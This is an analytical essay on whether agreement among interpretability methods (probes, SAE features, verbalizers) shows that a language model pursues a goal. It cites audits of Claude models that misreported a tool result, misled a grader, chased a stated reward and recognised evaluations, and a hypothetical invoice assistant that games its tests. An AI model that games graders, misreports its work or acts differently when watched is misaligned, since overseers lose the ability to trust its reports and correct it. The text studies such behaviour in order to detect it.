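Scored separately, each method looks decent, with a hit rate of 80%, a false-alarm rate of 20% and a Bayes factor of 4. If their errors were independent, both would raise a false alarm on 4 of the 100 controls, but they do so on 14. A second yes therefore raises the Bayes factor only from 4 to 5, rather than to 16. The correlation between their errors over all 200 cases is 0.5, which makes them equivalent to 1.3 independent methods.

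The controls have to resemble the organisms in everything but the aim, or the count of 14 joint false alarms will be too low. The table also needs to record a blank separately from a no wherever a method might be unable to detect the concept at all. It needs a lot of models too, because with 14 joint false alarms in 100 controls, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 22%, and the factor for two yeses could be as low as 3 or as high as 9. AuditBench's 56 models would give a less certain answer than 56 independent models, because they share 14 behaviours and the same methods probably fail on models with the same behaviour.

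Donnelly and colleagues could probably produce such a table soonest. They ran all their methods on the same labeled prompts, many with the marker and many without. They would have to choose a threshold for each method and then count the prompts on which the probe, the lens and the oracle were wrong together.

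## How much should agreement raise confidence that a model has a certain goal?

Auditors of a model about to be deployed can't count how often two methods are wrong together about its goals, because nobody knows what those goals are. They usually read a verbalizer's descriptions until they find an explanation for some odd behaviour, then look for a second method that supports it. How much the second method should raise their confidence depends on what it shares with the first and on exactly which claim both support.

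### Audits of Claude models

The misreported tool result is the best-supported case Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe. An automated search of Claude Opus 4.6's behaviour had found transcripts in which the model ignored surprising tool results. In the transcript they studied, the system prompt presented tool outputs as hidden from the user and told the model to report results accurately. The model reported 491 instead of the rigged tool's 492, and the verbalizer and an attribution graph both traced the 491 to a calculation the model had made before calling the tool.

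The agreement is good evidence, even though these two methods share a model and a transcript and the researchers already had the verbalizer's explanation in mind when they read the graph. A feature for numbers ending in 91 is hard to confuse with one for numbers ending in 92. The claim was also narrow, since it was only about where a number came from.

The claim closest to being about the model's goals got no such support. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. That is a sensible inference from the timing, but it depends on the verbalizer alone.

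The grader case in Claude Mythos Preview has weaker support. The descriptions presented the variable No_macro_used as a trick to mislead a grader. But the transcript included the script, which used a macro despite a claim that it did not, so a careful reader could have guessed the same motive without any activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sought corroboration in a different model, Opus 4.6, using the experiment where a system prompt rewarded even numbers and the user asked for an odd one.

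Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number without the reward line, and gave even numbers more often as the stated reward grew. The descriptions suggested that the model knew about the reward, suspected an alignment evaluation and was still weighing both kinds of answer. Steering with a description edited from "reward" to "penalty" made odd answers more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured a belief the model held before it chose a number. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* offers a weaker interpretation. The steering vector contains whatever the edit changed, so adding it could work much like telling the model in its prompt that even numbers incur a penalty. On this reading, the experiment shows that the model's internal state influences its choice, but not whether that state is a belief, a representation of the instructions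 or a leaning towards one kind of output.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview has a section on grader awareness that the model did not put into words. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the card, the audit used three internal methods: an SAE trained on a snapshot of the model taken during its later training, a set of emotion vectors (directions that separate stories about characters with different feelings), and a verbalizer built from an earlier version of the model. All three read activations from versions of one model, and SAE feature names such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion" already contain a judgement about motive.

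People tend to drop the qualifications when they repeat such readings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wrote that the descriptions "suggest" reasoning about a grader. The Institute for Security and Technology wrote in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that the model reasoned internally about how to avoid detection by the grader. It also reported Anthropic's statement that nearly all the severe incidents in the audit involved earlier internal versions. A goal reading from one version may therefore not apply to the version the public uses.

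### Evaluation awareness, where nobody can observe the truth

No record exists of whether a model believes it is being tested. For such cases, Cronbach and Meehl proposed setting out how a construct should relate to other things and then checking whether the measure behaves accordingly. Freiesleben (2026) defends this approach for tests of language models in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. He prefers it to a causal account, on which a test is valid only if the construct exists and causes the scores, because that account requires strong claims about what goes on inside a model.

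Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the same reasoning. They predicted that three manipulations would raise or lower the model's belief, then checked whether the verbalizer's measure changed in the predicted direction.

The measure flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. It flagged few transcripts of real use, even though some came from users attempting jailbreaks or making harmful requests, which somewhat resemble safety tests.

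They then steered the model, using vectors computed as the difference between activations on a prompt saying the model was being tested and on a matched control prompt. On all six evaluations they tried, steering towards awareness raised the measure and steering away lowered it. An earlier set of runs had covered nine alignment evaluations with steering away only. On six of these, the model showed almost no awareness to begin with, and on the other three the measure fell steadily as the steering got stronger.

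Finally, they made prompts more realistic, and the measure was equal or lower on all eleven evaluations.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* accepts that some internal state distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but denies that any of the manipulations shows this state to be a belief. A state that encoded artificial wording or benchmark formatting would respond to each manipulation just as a belief would. In Schupbach's terms, most of these results don't discriminate between the two explanations, because both account for them. The jailbreak traffic is a partial exception, since it resembles a safety test and still scored low.

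In better test cases, the two explanations would predict different results. One case would be a student's real homework question, formatted exactly like a benchmark item. The measure should be low if it tracks belief and high if it tracks format. The other would be a casual, realistic message containing one clear clue that a researcher wrote it, for which the predictions are reversed.

The measure can also be compared with the model's own remarks. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the same third-party summary, breaks down the turns in the Mythos Preview audits.

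| Evidence of evaluation awareness | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal evidence | 9.4% |
| Internal evidence only | 6.5% |
| Spoken remark only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

Clear internal evidence appears in 6.8% of turns, and the model openly mentions a test in 1.1%. Both occur together in 0.3% of turns, about four times the 0.07% expected if they were unrelated. However, the internal evidence appears in only about a quarter of the turns where the model mentions a test. Those mentions are the nearest thing to a known answer here, so a method that misses most of them can't give much reassurance when it finds nothing. One likely reason for the misses is sampling, because in the Opus 4.6 study the verbalizer missed such mentions when none of the sampled tokens fell on them.

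The table below sets out what the methods shared in each case.

| Case | Evidence | What the evidence shared | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool result, Opus 4.6 | Verbalizer and attribution graph | The model, the transcript, and researchers who knew the verbalizer's story before they read the graph | The number came from an earlier calculation |
| False flag, Mythos Preview | Verbalizer and visible code | The model and a transcript that suggests the motive by itself | The model was processing something about misleading a checker |
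| Reward for even numbers, Opus 4.6 | Verbalizer, steering and the model's answers | A verbalizer and a reconstructor that trained together | Information about the reward influences the answer |
| Evaluation awareness, Opus 4.6 | One verbalizer under three manipulations | The verbalizer, Claude graders, prompts that Claude rewrote, and steering prompts about testing | Some state differs between tests and ordinary use |

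None of the entries in the last column is a goal. The even-number experiment comes closest, because it links a represented reward to a choice, but it is a fragile toy case.

### Representing a goal and pursuing it

A model represents a grader if its activations carry information about one. It pursues the grader's approval if its choices depend on what the grader will accept, even when this would leave the user worse off. The invoice assistant could represent a grader for many innocent reasons. For example, the user's files include tests, and the assistant was trained on a lot of text about automatic checkers.

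*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) reviews philosophers' proposals for what more is needed to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to language models. On one account, an internal state is a desire only if the system tends to act in ways that would bring about the state's content, given what the system takes the world to be like. An account of intention adds that the state should be stable, fit with the system's other intentions, and play a part in planning.

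These conditions are hard to check by looking at a model's internals. When a model writes a rhyming couplet, it can settle on "hat" as the last word while "cat" continues to influence the line. The philosopher who studied this case took it as a sign that the model lacks the commitment that a human intention involves. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a fallback in mind when they plan, and choose a first plan that leaves it open. The internal finding fits both views, and Friedman and Duede think only behaviour in a range of situations could distinguish between them.

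The three methods are better at detecting that a model represents a goal than that it pursues one. A probe learns whatever separates two sets of texts, and a feature label summarises the texts that activate a feature. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* gives a reason to doubt that verbalizers do better, although they seem better placed because they can state an aim in a sentence. Its experiment used a natural language autoencoder's own reconstructor to turn several descriptions into vectors, then picked the description whose vector was closest to an activation. The verbalizer's description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Against a fluent description that differed from it in one false claim, it won only 60.2% of 35 comparisons, about one and a half standard errors above chance.

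"The assistant is thinking about its grader" and "the assistant is trying to satisfy its grader" also differ in one claim, which is about the assistant's aim. The experiment used a single released autoencoder and tested only claims that could be checked against the transcript, so it doesn't show how well verbalizers do on claims about aims. The paper treats claims about the transcript as the easiest case, so there is little reason to expect better results on aims.

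### Three hypotheses about the invoice assistant

The distinction greatly changes the calculation. Suppose that before using any internal method, the developers assign a 5% probability to the assistant pursuing its grader's approval, 25% to it only representing the grader, and 70% to neither. Suppose also that the probability that the probe, the features and the verbalizer all return a yes is 0.6 if the assistant pursues approval, 0.6 if it only represents the grader, and 0.02 if neither is true. The first two of these probabilities are equal because a method that detects a concept will detect it whether or not the model acts on it.

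All three methods return a yes. The total probability of that result is

$$0.05 \times 0.6 + 0.25 \times 0.6 + 0.70 \times 0.02 = 0.030 + 0.150 + 0.014 = 0.194$$

Dividing each term by the total gives the new probabilities.

| Hypothesis | Before | After three-way agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues the grader's approval | 5% | 15.5% |
| Only represents the grader | 25% | 77.3% |
| Neither | 70% | 7.2% |

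The probability that the assistant represents the grader, whether or not it pursues the grader's approval, has risen from 30% to about 93%. The probability that it pursues that approval has risen from 5% to about 15%. A developer who reports that "three methods agree on the grader" is describing the first increase, but a hurried reader will probably think the statement is about pursuing approval.

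Agreement raises the probability of pursuit only by making "neither" less likely. It leaves the odds between pursuing and only representing at 1 to 5, where they started, because it is equally probable under both. If $p$ is the prior probability of pursuit and $r$ that of mere representation, no amount of this kind of agreement can raise the probability of pursuit above

$$\frac{p}{p + r} = \frac{0.05}{0.30} = 16.7\%$$

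Agreement among ten methods could not exceed that figure, even if their errors were fully independent. The three-way agreement has a Bayes factor of only about 3.5 as evidence that the model pursues the goal.

All these inputs are invented, so it is worth seeing which of them matter.

| Change to the assumptions | Represents the grader | Pursues its approval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 15% |
| Agreement never happens if neither is true (0 instead of 0.02) | 100% | 17% |
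| Talk of tests often produces agreement (0.2 instead of 0.02) | 56% | 9% |
| Pursuit is rarer beforehand (1%, with 29% for only representing) | 93% | 3% |
| Pursuit is commoner beforehand (15%, with 15% for only representing) | 93% | 46% |
| Agreement is half as likely if the assistant only represents the grader (0.3) | 88% | 25% |
| Agreement is a tenth as likely if the assistant only represents the grader (0.06) | 76% | 51% |

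Better controls for the topic would lower the 0.02 further, but it is already so low that this would barely change the probability of pursuit. The prior has a larger effect. It should reflect how often this kind of training produces models that chase their graders, and what the assistant has visibly done. Code that sorts only the invoices in the test file is evidence of pursuit. The developers should count it once, in the prior, and not again when the verbalizer describes the same code.

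The other is the last two rows, where the methods return a yes less often for an assistant that only represents the grader. The developers could claim this only if they had run the methods on such models, for instance on a version of the assistant that has read about graders but has never been rewarded by one.

A behavioural test can separate the hypotheses directly. The developers could ask the assistant for the same sorting function and mention a new, pointless check, such as a script that only looks for the words "all invoices sorted" in the log. An assistant that wants approval might print the words and leave the sorting undone. One that merely represents the grader should write the function anyway. An assistant with only a habit of special-casing test files should not exploit the new check either, because the habit doesn't cover it.

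Suppose that the assistant games the new behavioural test with probability 0.7 if it pursues approval and 0.1 otherwise, and that it does game the test. This result alone would raise the probability that it pursues approval from 5% to 27%, more than the three-way agreement did. Added to the agreement, it raises the probability from 15% to 56%. The agreement still helps because it had nearly ruled out "neither", so only two serious candidates remained when the test was run.

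### The model as a common source of error

The calculation assumes that the model's activations accurately reflect its goals. But a model could represent its own goals incorrectly, and methods that read that representation correctly would then all give the same wrong answer.

People do something similar. In an experiment by Johansson and colleagues (2005), which *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* discusses, participants chose the more attractive of two faces. On some trials, the researchers secretly swapped the photographs before asking participants to explain their choice. Many didn't notice, and gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. The researchers could tell that these explanations were wrong only because they had a separate record of the choice.

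The invoice assistant might represent itself as better or worse than it is. Training with the grader may have taught it to special-case test files, while its representation of itself comes from text about helpful assistants. A self-report, a verbalizer copied from the assistant and a feature for "acting helpfully" could then all indicate that it is trying to help. Or its training data may have included so many accounts of AI systems cheating their graders that it represents itself as one of them, even though it mostly writes honest code.

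Agreement between methods can raise confidence only so far if some models misrepresent their own goals. Suppose that 5% of assistants without a certain goal still represent themselves as having it. Methods that read this representation perfectly would all report the goal in each of those assistants, so the Bayes factor for the goal could not exceed 1/0.05 = 20. Adding more internal methods would not raise this limit, because they would read the same mistaken representation.

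A model might also deliberately hide information, which a verbalizer could help reveal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that a verbalizer may report honestly even where the model would not, because training rewards it for encoding the activation as completely as possible, regardless of the model's reasons for hiding something. They also speculate that a verbalizer is less able to add its own conclusions than a model reporting on itself, because it receives one activation rather than the whole conversation.

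Some evidence supports this. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used twelve model organisms trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The verbalizers came from the four original models and had no part in this training, but their descriptions still stated the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave a verbalizer the difference between such an organism's activations and its original model's, and recovered the word for most organisms.

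A secret word is an easy target, however. The organisms must use the word to produce the hints, and a verbalizer might guess some words from the hints in the text. Blasi Núñez and colleagues also tried their method on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. This general tendency is closer to a goal than a word is. The method did better than a baseline that used only the model's outputs, but worse than the best techniques for comparing two versions of a model.

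The experiment with secret words suggests building the verbalizer, as a precaution, from a version of the model that predates the suspect training. A verbalizer copied from the finished assistant could inherit a tendency to avoid mentioning the grader. One copied from an earlier version can't have picked up that tendency from the grader, but its readings may be less accurate if training has changed the layout of the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report good transfer between versions of a model but say they did not study it carefully.

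The opposite problem is that some information can't be put into words from the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on some behaviour. The model may be unable to describe its trigger even though other techniques can find it. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* tests for the milder case of knowledge that a model can't or won't state. One test uses English essays by writers with nine different native languages and checks whether a verbalizer reveals each writer's native language. The native language is a fact about the text that helps the model predict the next word, but a goal might influence the model's choices without the model ever needing to describe it.

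A verbalizer's failure to mention the goal counts against a probe's positive result only if the verbalizer has described such a goal in a model known to have one.

### Many imperfect signals, or tests of behaviour

Developers rarely have one decisive method, so it is reasonable to combine several weak ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses four lines of evidence to conclude that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely" in the company's models. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment of current ones each support the claim that such misalignment is unlikely. Experience with training processes that researchers designed to be adversarial and an examination of the training the models actually received each support the weaker claim that it is somewhat unlikely.

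Moving from "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely" to "very unlikely" requires the four claims to be partly independent, and they probably are. For example, an error in examining the training data need not affect an audit of the finished model. But experience with earlier models is reassuring only if the assessments of those models were right. Those assessments presumably relied on similar methods, so two of the four claims could share errors. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, but Claude has the same background as the models being assessed.

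Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, where the company had previously called it very low. The card refers to the *Risk Report*, which attributes the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, keeps the assessment at low.

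*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a November commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that Mythos 5.2 is better at acting covertly than its predecessors. According to the commentary, Anthropic accepts that this weakens the claim based on the alignment assessment, but thinks the other claims would support its conclusions anyway. Mowshowitz broadly agrees for now. Anthropic's argument holds to the extent that the other claims don't also depend on catching covert behaviour. The claim based on experience with earlier models does depend on that, while the claim based on examining the training depends on it much less.

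Friedman and Duede argue that internal methods used alone are too coarse to establish beliefs, desires or intentions, because they can't rule out similar states such as acceptance, which means treating a claim as good enough to act on without believing it. Acceptance may change when only the practical stakes change, but belief should not. A probe fitted on true and false statements could detect either one, so a researcher has to vary the situation and watch what the model does to tell them apart.

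They list four things to vary: the model's training and standing instructions, the kind of prompt, the available tools, and how much of the earlier conversation the model can see. For the invoice assistant, that would mean changing what the grader rewards, whether the user or a script checks the code, whether the assistant can open the test file, and whether it can still see that tests exist. An assistant that pursues approval should adapt its behavior to each change so that it still satisfies the grader.

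They are right about pursuit, as the three-hypothesis calculation shows. The usual kind of internal agreement does not change the odds that a model pursues a goal rather than only representing it. Only evidence that is more likely in one case than the other can change them. They acknowledge a weakness in their own approach, which is that a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being observed. For example, an assistant that recognised the pointless log check as a test might sort the invoices perfectly. The *Risk Report* lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

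Internal methods are therefore most useful for planning and checking the behavioural tests. If a verbalizer's descriptions keep mentioning a checker in one kind of conversation, the developers know to vary that kind of conversation in their tests. If the descriptions mention an evaluation during a behavioural test, a good result is weaker evidence. A false reading then wastes some tests, but the developers don't treat it as proof that the assistant has the suspected goal.

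### A checklist for a claimed agreement

Someone who reads that several methods agree on a model's goal can ask the following questions.

| Question | Why it matters | What to do if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Do the methods agree on an aim, and not just on a topic or concept? | Three-way agreement can make representation 93% likely and pursuit 15% likely | Report only the weaker claim |
| Did the researchers fix their thresholds, features and matching rules in advance? | Among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance | Repeat the comparison on new transcripts |
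| Did different sources write the labels, the verbalizer's starting summaries and the final judgements? | Three frontier judges from different companies counted as 1.4 independent ones | Replace one source, ideally with people or a very different model |
| Has a reader that did not train with the verbalizer checked its descriptions? | A verbalizer trained on false summaries reconstructed activations well while its claims stayed false | Use a fresh probe or a separately trained reconstructor, as in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* |
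| Do the methods add anything to a strong reader of the transcript alone? | In the largest test on natural behaviour, no tool improved the predictions | Treat the transcript as the evidence |
| Do the methods return a no on honest models doing similar work? | Talk of tests can trigger every method at once | Add such controls before adding methods |
| Do scores for the aim match each other better than they match scores for other concepts? | Models' ratings of their own states matched the right probe in only 9 of 32 cases | Score several concepts and compare |
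| Do the activations come from before anyone asked the model about its aim? | A question shifted probe scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations | Rerun the probe on the original reply |
| Could each method have detected the aim if it were there? | An SAE trained on generic text had no feature for a model organism's real aim | Count a blank as missing, not as a no |
| Does anyone know how often the methods are wrong together? | Two methods with a Bayes factor of 4 each may reach 5 together, not 16 | Use the factor for one method |
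| Does the model's behaviour follow the aim when the situation changes? | Internal methods can share the model's own mistakes about itself | Leave the odds between representing and pursuing where they were |

Some answers matter more than others. If the methods also give positive results on honest models, their agreement is weak evidence whatever the other answers are, because the second and third methods may only be duplicating the first. If nobody has varied the situation and watched how the model behaves, good answers to the other ten questions can show that the model represents the goal, but not that it pursues it.
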